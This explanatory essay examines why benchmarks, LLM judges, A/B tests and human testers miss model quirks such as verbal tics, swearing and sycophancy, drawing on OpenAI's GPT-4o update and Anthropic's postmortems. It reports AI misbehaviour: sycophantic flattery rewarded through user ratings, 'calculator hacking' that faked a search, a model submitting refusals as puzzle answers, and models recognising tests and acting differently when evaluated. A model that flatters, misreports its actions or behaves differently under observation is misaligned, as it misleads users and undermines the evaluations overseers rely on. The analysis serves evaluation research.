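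Most users would never see this swearing, because almost all of it appears in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. It is therefore less of a nuisance than the goblins, but it is still good evidence that a quirk can fill the stored text of a benchmark run without showing up in the score.

### Why the swearing runs failed more often

The Economist's article also reports that runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% overall. Swearing seems to be linked to performance, so the scores may have reflected the quirk after all.

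The 12% seems to come from only 33 runs. Vals AI reports that models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote the f‑word in 33 graded runs and failed 29 of them, which gives a 12% success rate. If the figure does come from those runs, it leaves out nearly all the runs in which a model wrote only "wtf", which was far more common. With so few runs, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. Even 27% is below 39%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

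Task difficulty alone could explain the lower success rate in runs with swearing. Suppose models solve 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, 58% of tasks are easy, and models swear only on the hard ones. The overall success rate is then 39% (0.58 × 60 + 0.42 × 10), while the rate in runs with swearing is 10%. Swearing has no effect on the outcome in this invented case, because task difficulty makes both swearing and failure more likely.

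The results for Inkling 2 Small fit this account fairly well. It never used the f-word in a run of fewer than 100 steps, but did so in 29 of the 370 runs that lasted at least 500. Long runs tend to be those where the agent is stuck. Of the 48 graded runs with the word, 46 failed, but so did about 75% of all graded runs. Because 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing, searching for swear words would be a poor way to find failures. Vals AI also warns that the benchmarks with the longest runs have the most swearing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of run length from that of the task.

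In MiMo V2.6 Pro, by contrast, 24 of the 35 steps containing the f-word came in the first half of a run, often within the first few dozen steps, so the swearing didn't require a long, frustrating run. A better test would take one model's repeated attempts at the same task and compare those that contained swearing with those that didn't. If the success rates still differed, swearing might at least be an early sign that an attempt was going wrong.

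### When a language model does the grading

Requests for advice or a short story have no stored answer, so developers often have the model's responses scored by an LLM judge, a language model that either marks one response or picks the better of two. Because the judge sees the wording, the wording can affect the score, and a quirk can even raise it.

Suppose a judge compares a new model's answers with an old model's. In 70% of the comparisons one answer is clearly better, and each model wins half of those. In the other 30% the answers are equally good, but only the new model uses playful metaphors, and the judge picks the answer with the metaphor 60% of the time. The new model then wins 35% + 18% = 53% of all comparisons. Its developer sees a lead of 53% to 47% and may well describe the model as more helpful. If the developer also uses the judge's choices as a reward signal, training will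 produce more metaphors. Something similar happened with OpenAI's Nerdy reward, whether a model or people supplied its scores.

Length was the first preference of this kind to receive much attention. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, and it favoured longer ones. To correct for this, its developers in 2024 fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then used it to estimate how often each language model would win if the lengths were equal. Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) introduced a similar correction that year for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Its votes come from people, so the problem also affects human judges.

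These corrections make rankings fairer, but they don't help much in finding a new quirk. They work only for features that somebody has already named and counted, and nobody had included goblins among them. They also reduce those features' influence on the score, so a model could become much wordier while its corrected score stayed the same.

Another possible remedy is to tell the judge to disregard style, but this may not work. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post about an informal experiment, reports that models from major laboratories were still biased when evaluating answers that contained profanity, even after being told explicitly to consider only the content and not the tone. This is one person's experiment with one very conspicuous feature. A judge might find it easier to set aside a mild preference for metaphors,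 though a developer would also be less likely to notice it.

Some benchmarks deliberately use judges to measure a model's manner. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a test by the researcher Sam Paech, in which one model plays an easily influenced user through 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT‑5, as the judge, rates the intensity of behaviours such as excessive flattery and the encouragement of delusions from 1 to 3. It also gives credit for protective behaviour, such as contradicting a harmful claim or recommending professional help.

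The benchmark then combines these ratings into a weighted average from 0 to 100. GPT‑5 scored 87 and DeepSeek‑R1‑0528 scored 22.4, a gap wide enough to be informative. But two models could both score 70 even if one flatters users more and makes up for it by recommending help more often. Paech publishes the conversations and evaluations, so readers can check for this. The judge also works from a list of behaviours, so it will probably miss a quirk that is not on the list.

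### Scores broken down by concept

One way to counter dilution is to break a score into much smaller parts. Benchmark authors sometimes label prompts by topic, but the labels are broad and take work to produce. Bohacek and colleagues offer an automatic method called Competency Gaps.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of signals. Each signal tends to respond to one kind of content, and software gives it a description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The researchers call these signals concepts. They run each benchmark input through the model, measure how strongly each concept responds, and average over the length of the text so that long inputs don't dominate. The score for a concept is then a weighted average of the model's marks:

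concept score = sum of (mark × concept's activation) ÷ sum of the concept's activations

Suppose a concept has activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Its ordinary score is 67%, but its score for the concept is only (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 1.0, or 10%, because it failed the question that involved the concept most.

The researchers tried the method on five open models, focusing on Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks. The model did well on concepts related to programming and promises to help, but badly on concepts such as politely refusing an inappropriate request or maintaining professional boundaries. The researchers connect this pattern with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, which earlier studies had found by other means. The scores changed little when they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving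 out a random fifth of the questions.

They also measured how much each benchmark involved each concept. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, and 314 concepts appeared in none of them, including several about an assistant explaining its own limitations. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. But the researchers suggest that developers may neglect weaknesses their benchmarks don't test, or have little incentive to fix them.

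Question difficulty complicates concept scores, as it does with swearing. A concept may have a low score because the model handles it badly, or because it appears in the hardest questions. The researchers acknowledge this and have not yet corrected for it. The narrowest concepts are also likely to have the least reliable scores, because each appears in only a few questions.

A more basic limit is that the method misses stylistic quirks, because it measures concepts in the benchmark's input and takes its scores from the benchmark's own scoring function. If the model mentions a goblin in its answer, neither the measured concepts nor the score changes. In principle, a developer could replace the correctness scores with a 1 for every answer that mentions a goblin. The same formula would then show which subjects bring out the habit, but the developer would already have to suspect it.

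### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, the full record of an attempt, often keeps the text that a score leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts in its study. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts and noted anything odd. They then measured the length and composition of all transcripts, searched them for phrases, and used GPT‑4.1 to check some messages for particular kinds of statement.

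The most serious discovery was that a model labelled B4 hardly engaged with the puzzle in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as its solution. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The score counted these attempts as failures, as if the model had tried and lacked the skill. The Institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve those puzzles.

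The staff also noticed that a model labelled A1 wrote emotionally. One of its messages about giving up began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". They used GPT‑4.1 to check this "for fun", and it found idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of A1's messages. None of the other models used emotional language, and only one used idioms. A pass rate would not have shown this, and neither would a keyword list written before anyone had read the transcripts.

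The 30% figure is a rough estimate. It comes from a small selection of solved and unsolved puzzles, and the staff spot-checked the labels but didn't measure GPT‑4.1's error rate. The scan also left out the models' hidden reasoning, where Vals AI later found almost all of MiMo V2.6 Pro's swearing. A similar scan of that model would probably have missed its most obvious habit.

Cost is one reason evaluators don't examine everything. Checking 90 transcripts of failed attempts for one kind of statement cost the Institute about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 for each kind of statement, though successful attempts are shorter and would cost less. A word search costs almost nothing, but evaluators have to know which word to search for.

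### The case for aggregate scores

Aggregate scores are still a good way to compare what models can do, which is their purpose. In the Institute's study, the newest models solved two to four times as many puzzles as those from early 2024, and the improvement was fairly steady from one release to the next. That trend would be hard to see as clearly by reading 6,390 transcripts. The Institute calls pass rates "central" to assessing performance and risk, and still uses them as its main statistic in pre-release tests.

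Averaging hides changes that affect only a small share of prompts, but it also makes the comparison reliable by preventing a few lucky answers from deciding which model looks better. A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts and 8 points on 25.

Published results sometimes include more than one score. Vals AI (2025) ranked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 third on its overall index and third on the coding benchmark Terminal Bench. It also reported that the model did poorly on several other tests, including Vals AI's own case law benchmark, and was much faster and cheaper than a larger Claude model. A law firm could make a sensible decision from these results, but it would learn nothing about the model's prose.

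Verbal tics should be counted separately, not subtracted from a benchmark score. If they lowered the score, two models with the same score might differ in ability, in style or in both, and the score would be less useful for its original purpose. Vals AI counted swear words in transcripts of benchmark runs and reported the counts apart from the scores. Its readers can see that MiMo V2.6 Pro swears a great deal, but the swearing doesn't lower the model's programming score.

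## Why fixed prompts and test settings rarely trigger a quirk

Counting how often a model mentions goblins in its benchmark answers can reveal the quirk only if the benchmark triggers it. Often it doesn't, because benchmark prompts differ from what people type into a chatbot, and the tested system may differ from the one the public uses.

### Conditions that a test set lacks

Many quirks appear only under certain conditions. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from the Nerdy personality, and a test that ran every prompt with the default personality would have missed them. Other habits may appear only in long conversations, in a particular language or subject, or under a company's own system prompt. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of polite and rude prompts in several languages, concluded that the tone of earlier turns affected a model's answers more than the politeness of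 the latest prompt, though the pattern varied between models and languages. Many benchmark prompts have no earlier turns, so they can't show this effect.

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Eight personalities, 20 languages, 30 subjects and three conversation lengths make 14,400 combinations, and a single answer from each would provide very little evidence of how often a quirk occurs there.

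People also choose test prompts to catch the failures they already expect. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real user prompts that made earlier models produce harmful content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared the results of these tests with what happened in ChatGPT after each release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The tests had predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, little better than chance.

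Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. The tests recorded no failures for it in any model, but its rate in real answers rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.1. In another case, sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 real answers between GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, while the failure rate on the test prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%.

OpenAI had tracked those harms for several releases, but a new behaviour is harder to plan for. GPT‑5.1 sometimes opened its web browser to do a sum and then behaved as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A list of earlier models' failures is unlikely to have included this behaviour.

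### How many answers it takes

Even under the right conditions, a rare behaviour may not turn up in a small test. If its prevalence is p, the chance that one answer lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in 2,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 500 prompts is 1 − 0.9995^500, or about 22%. The laboratory would need about 6,000 answers for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, that number is 3 divided by the prevalence. By the same rule, if 500 answers contain no goblins, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%.

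A single mention of a goblin looks like an accident, so a quirk usually has to appear several times before anyone notices it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 answers, they could then rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. They also warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is just under 10%.

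Detecting a change takes still more answers. OpenAI reported a 175% rise in goblin mentions after GPT‑5.1 but published no rate, so the base rates here are invented. Suppose the old model mentions goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the new one in 2.75. Call these rates p₁ and p₂. If the laboratory collects n answers from each model, the difference it measures has a standard error of:

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

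At the usual 5% level, the laboratory accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all tests would fall short through bad luck. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a "power" of 80%), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives:

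n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.000375 / 0.000175² ≈ 96,000 answers per model

In samples of that size, the old model would mention goblins about 10 times and the new one about 26 times. The formula is only approximate when counts are this small, but the order of magnitude is right.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the base rate. If the old model mentioned goblins once in 100 answers, about 940 answers per model would be enough to detect the same proportional rise. Smaller rises take many more answers to detect. OpenAI found a 52% rise for "gremlin", and detecting that would take about 730,000 answers per model if the base rate were 1 in 10,000.

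These formulas assume that the answers are independent. A laboratory could get 100,000 answers by running 500 prompts 200 times each, but repeating a prompt that gives the model no opportunity to use a metaphor will not produce one. If the quirk cannot occur under the test's conditions, p is zero there, and increasing n will not reveal it.

### Testing one system and releasing another

A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, software that sends each request to a particular model or server, and sometimes a memory of past conversations. Outside researchers usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection for other programs that leaves out many of these additions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of flattery in language models, 96% of which tested the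 models mainly through APIs.

Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the API and the consumer website. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, GPT‑4o judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. The researchers also used 1,000 quarrels told once from each side, and counted it as moral sycophancy if a model cleared both parties.

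The websites generally gave more flattering answers. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would raise a behaviour from 20% of API answers to about 65% of website answers. But DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of quarrels through the API and only 43% on its website. Klem and Peters also describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, which found more overt praise from GPT‑4o through the API than in ChatGPT, and almost no difference for GPT‑5. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by adding a standard amount.

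The comparison doesn't show which part of the website causes the difference, because outsiders can't switch off its system prompt or routing. It also didn't measure verbal tics, although softened criticism is at least partly a matter of tone. A system prompt can affect tics too. In Codex but not in ChatGPT, GPT‑5.5 had an instruction against mentioning goblins, so a count of goblin mentions in either product would have been a poor guide to the other.

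### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has twice explained in detail how its models' answers got worse without its tests detecting the decline. Most of the causes were engineering faults, not habits learned in training, but the tests missed them for reasons that also apply to quirks.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs from August and early September of that year, when users complained of worse answers. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The third came from a compiler, software that translates the model's calculations for a particular chip, and sometimes excluded the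 most likely next piece of text.

The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how servers shared their load made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The requests were not independent, however, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. The postmortem gives no comparable shares for the other two bugs.

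Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. For example, a stray Thai word in the middle of a solution may not change the final number. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, and it added a test for unexpected characters.

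A second round of complaints followed in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users of Claude Code had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the problems to three changes.

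| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Nothing, despite code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
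| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | No decline at first; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The bug affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour and then resumed, and few testers would think to wait an hour between prompts. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests these changes affected. It says the API was unaffected, so an outside researcher who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

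Anthropic added the instruction to write less to try to fix a stylistic quirk, Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to write at great length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran more evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed the drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

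### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT‑5.2 a set of transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from a real user. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also suggests that models rely on format. When its experiments separated format from context, the best open model scored 0.622, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and several others did no better than chance.

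A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in each of six open models, internal activity differed between test prompts and real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that the model recognized a test, and the internal difference barely predicted which answers gave such a sign.

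Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed and mostly concerns safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and earned better safety scores. In other experiments it cites, researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by directly altering its internal signal of being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarks about being tested had little effect on what a model did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a model because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The problem may grow, since OpenAI reported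 in March 2026 that its o3 model reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on, and that newer models showed the same tendency.

Some evidence suggests that test-like wording affects style. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT‑OSS‑20B the same arithmetic problems in exam-like and everyday wording. With the exam-like wording, the model's reasoning was about 300 to 360 characters longer, and it was much less likely to reply with the answer alone. But the exam-like wording asked for step-by-step work and the everyday wording asked for just the answer, so the model may have been following instructions. In another comparison, praise for caution led to more hedging than praise for confidence, but the difference was only two or three runs out of 24 in each group.

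In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied only what they told copies of GPT‑5.2 about their observers. The copies held 100 debates about machine consciousness, 20 under each of five descriptions. For each debate, the researchers measured the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio rose during a debate by about 24% to 25% when the prompt described the debate as under observation and evaluation, and by 17.7% when it described an audience of researchers who were not monitoring it. But the ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the debates with an audience had longer messages, so length may explain part of the gap. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models described their own personality more flatteringly when told that they were taking a personality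 survey, though this concerns the content of their answers more than their style.

In all three studies, the researchers supplied the cue themselves, so none shows that a model changes its writing style when it detects a test on its own. There is also no evidence that GPT‑5.1 or its successors suppressed goblin references during evaluations. A simpler explanation for the quirk's rarity in tests is that a question answered with a single number leaves little room for metaphor. A better experiment would add a subtle sign of testing to ordinary requests, without changing the kind of answer requested, and compare how often the quirk appears with and without that sign.

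### Would more prompts solve the problem?

Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 6,000 raises the probability of seeing a 1-in-2,000 behaviour from 22% to 95%, provided the behaviour is equally common among the new prompts. But adding test runs gets expensive for agents. Vals AI's search for swearing averaged about 2,000 runs per model. With that many runs, a model that swore in one run out of 10,000 would have had only about an 18% chance of swearing even once.

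Adding prompts from the same source leaves the same gaps. A laboratory learns nothing about the Nerdy personality from a thousand more arithmetic questions asked under the default one. Only 2.5% of real traffic uses Nerdy, so a laboratory sampling that traffic at random would need 40,000 prompts to get 1,000 Nerdy ones. Running 1,000 prompts under each personality, then weighting the results by each one's share of traffic, would take fewer. That works for a short menu of settings, but it would not have helped with the Claude Code bug, because nobody knew that an hour's pause mattered.

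Adding more prompts also doesn't help if the test runs on the wrong system. A million extra requests to Anthropic's API in April 2026 would still have missed that bug. Replaying real conversations with a new model brings the prompts much closer to actual use, but according to Williams and colleagues, the developer must still generate enough answers and have an audit sensitive enough to find the odd behaviour among them.

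## What user ratings and testers' impressions catch and miss

A live trial avoids many of the problems with fixed prompts, because real users bring their own questions, settings and long conversations. OpenAI ran one before releasing the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. The users liked the new model, but some of the company's own testers had doubts. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

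### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

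An invented example shows how changes that look safe separately can do this in combination. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 20% of the total weight, the candid answer keeps a small lead:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08

If it adds both, the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins:

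0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Its two accounts also differ slightly on the signal's role. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter post, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training and blames too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second post describes the signal as an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

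Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT‑4o, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and then A/B tested these with some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

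Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no flattery test that could settle the matter, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests, and it chose to launch the model.

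The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

### Why flattery is worse than a verbal tic

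If someone asks whether to quit a job, mentioning a goblin in the answer doesn't change the advice, but flattery can change it from "wait until you have another offer" to "trust your instincts".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, so thumbs ratings would have favored the model that gave worse advice.

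In a second experiment, 804 people read prepared answers to an invented conflict, some in a humanlike style and some in a machine-like one. Flattery had similar effects in both styles, which suggests that removing the gushing language would not remove the harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

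Flattery is also harder to define than a tic. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who admits they probably did something wrong and a model that replies, "You did what is right for you." The reply both contradicts and flatters the user, and no list of words would reliably catch it.

The worst outcomes linked to flattery are far more serious than any harm from a model mentioning goblins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases span much more than the few days when HH was the default model, and we can't tell from the reporting how much flattery contributed to each one.

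Still, in both incidents a reward signal favoured something OpenAI had not intended, the evaluations looked normal, and people noticed the problem first. The lesson about A/B tests applies less closely to the goblins. Users tended to like flattery, so the test results supported launching HH. OpenAI has not published ratings for answers that mentioned goblins, and the effect may have been too small to change the average. A harmless tic is also a much weaker reason to delay a launch than a model's encouragement of rash decisions.

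### How an A/B test can approve a quirk

An A/B test compares whole models. Suppose an update improves a model's coding, which raises its share of thumbs-up ratings by 3 points, but also introduces a tic that lowers it by 1 point. The new model wins by 2 points, so the developer releases it with the tic. The developer can't see the problem in the ratings because a thumbs-up doesn't record what the user liked.

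Return visits are just as ambiguous. A person may come back because the last answer was useful, because it was wrong and they have to ask again, or because they enjoy being flattered. A company that releases only the model versions that raise return visits will gradually select for anything that brings people back, even if no reward signal in training measures it.

Pooling everyone's ratings hides a minority who strongly dislike the change. If 90% of users rate the new model 2 points higher and the other 10% rate it 8 points lower, the average still rises:

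0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT‑4o update, so 10% would have been 50 million people. A developer could look for such a group by examining the spread of the ratings as well as the average, but many people rarely rate responses.

The result also depends on the old model. HH replaced GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. Sam Altman later acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A test of HH against GG could show that users preferred even more flattery, but not that both versions flattered them too much.

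### Does a charming habit wear thin?

A small joke may please a reader the first time and irritate them by the fiftieth. People who run online experiments have long known that early results can mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes the novelty effect, in which people's desire to use something new fades over time. Users can also need time to get used to a change, in which case a short test makes it look worse than it is.

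In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of repeated exposure to a warm manner. They altered the internal activity of the open model Llama‑3.1‑70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly and personal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

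People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the colder manner. The researchers conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

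But over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions, mostly in the final week. A developer who tracked only return visits might therefore see success even though users were enjoying the conversations less.

In another trial, the appeal of flattery lasted longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT‑4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People consistently rated the sycophantic version higher for helpfulness and for making them feel understood, and they felt more understood over time. Each session lasted at least seven turns, so if each turn brought one reply, people who finished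 the study with the sycophantic version read at least 84 of its replies without clearly tiring of the flattery.

They reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A longer A/B test would have missed this if its questions had covered only the chatbot.

Neither study tested a verbal tic. Praise can adapt to whatever a person is discussing, but a tic such as mentioning goblins stays the same, so people probably tire of it sooner. OpenAI's history of the habit describes the goblins as "funny at first", but the growing number of reports from employees concerned the company. A direct test would give people models with and without the tic for several weeks and compare their ratings session by session.

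### What testers notice

The Model Behavior team did better at evaluating HH than every automated check. Its members did not need a test for flattery, because a person who talks to a model for an hour can react to something that nobody listed in advance.

Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team may have discussed it there without including it in the formal review. If the warning was as specific as those employees suggest, OpenAI had less excuse for overruling it. The milder version clearly favors OpenAI, and some of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously.

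Even a specific warning is hard to weigh against a measurement. A manager who hears that a model "feels off" can't tell from that how many answers are affected or how bad they are, while an A/B test gives a figure with a margin of error. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

Testers are also few, so they mostly find common habits. HH's flattery was apparently frequent enough to show up in ordinary conversation. Someone who reads 200 answers has only about an 18% chance of seeing a tic that occurs once in a thousand answers, and would probably forget it if they saw it.

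People can also stop noticing a habit they see every day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model on 3 March, says that tone problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". OpenAI had cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." after users complained, and it published pairs of answers to show the improvement. It praised the new model's answer about dating in San Francisco for omitting the old opening, "you're not broken". But the same answer later reassures the user with "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure".

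Three of the new model's sample answers also end with a passage that begins "If you want". On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to reduce teaser-style phrasing in GPT‑5.3 Instant and gave "If you want…" as its first example. The staff who chose the samples presumably read them closely, but either missed this habit or did not mind it. The old model's answers ended in much the same way, so a side-by-side comparison would not have drawn attention to it.

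### What complaints reveal

Users found the problem with HH within two days, but by then everyone had the update. Complaints also come from people who care enough to write, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how many other users are unhappy.

Some of the people most affected by flattery do not complain. In March 2025, before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that they had alerted the company to the new behaviour. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it did not know how common such exchanges were.

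Complaints are better at revealing a sudden change than a lasting fault. OpenAI ended the immediate crisis by going back to GG, although GG was also too flattering. OpenAI kept GG partly to preserve the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

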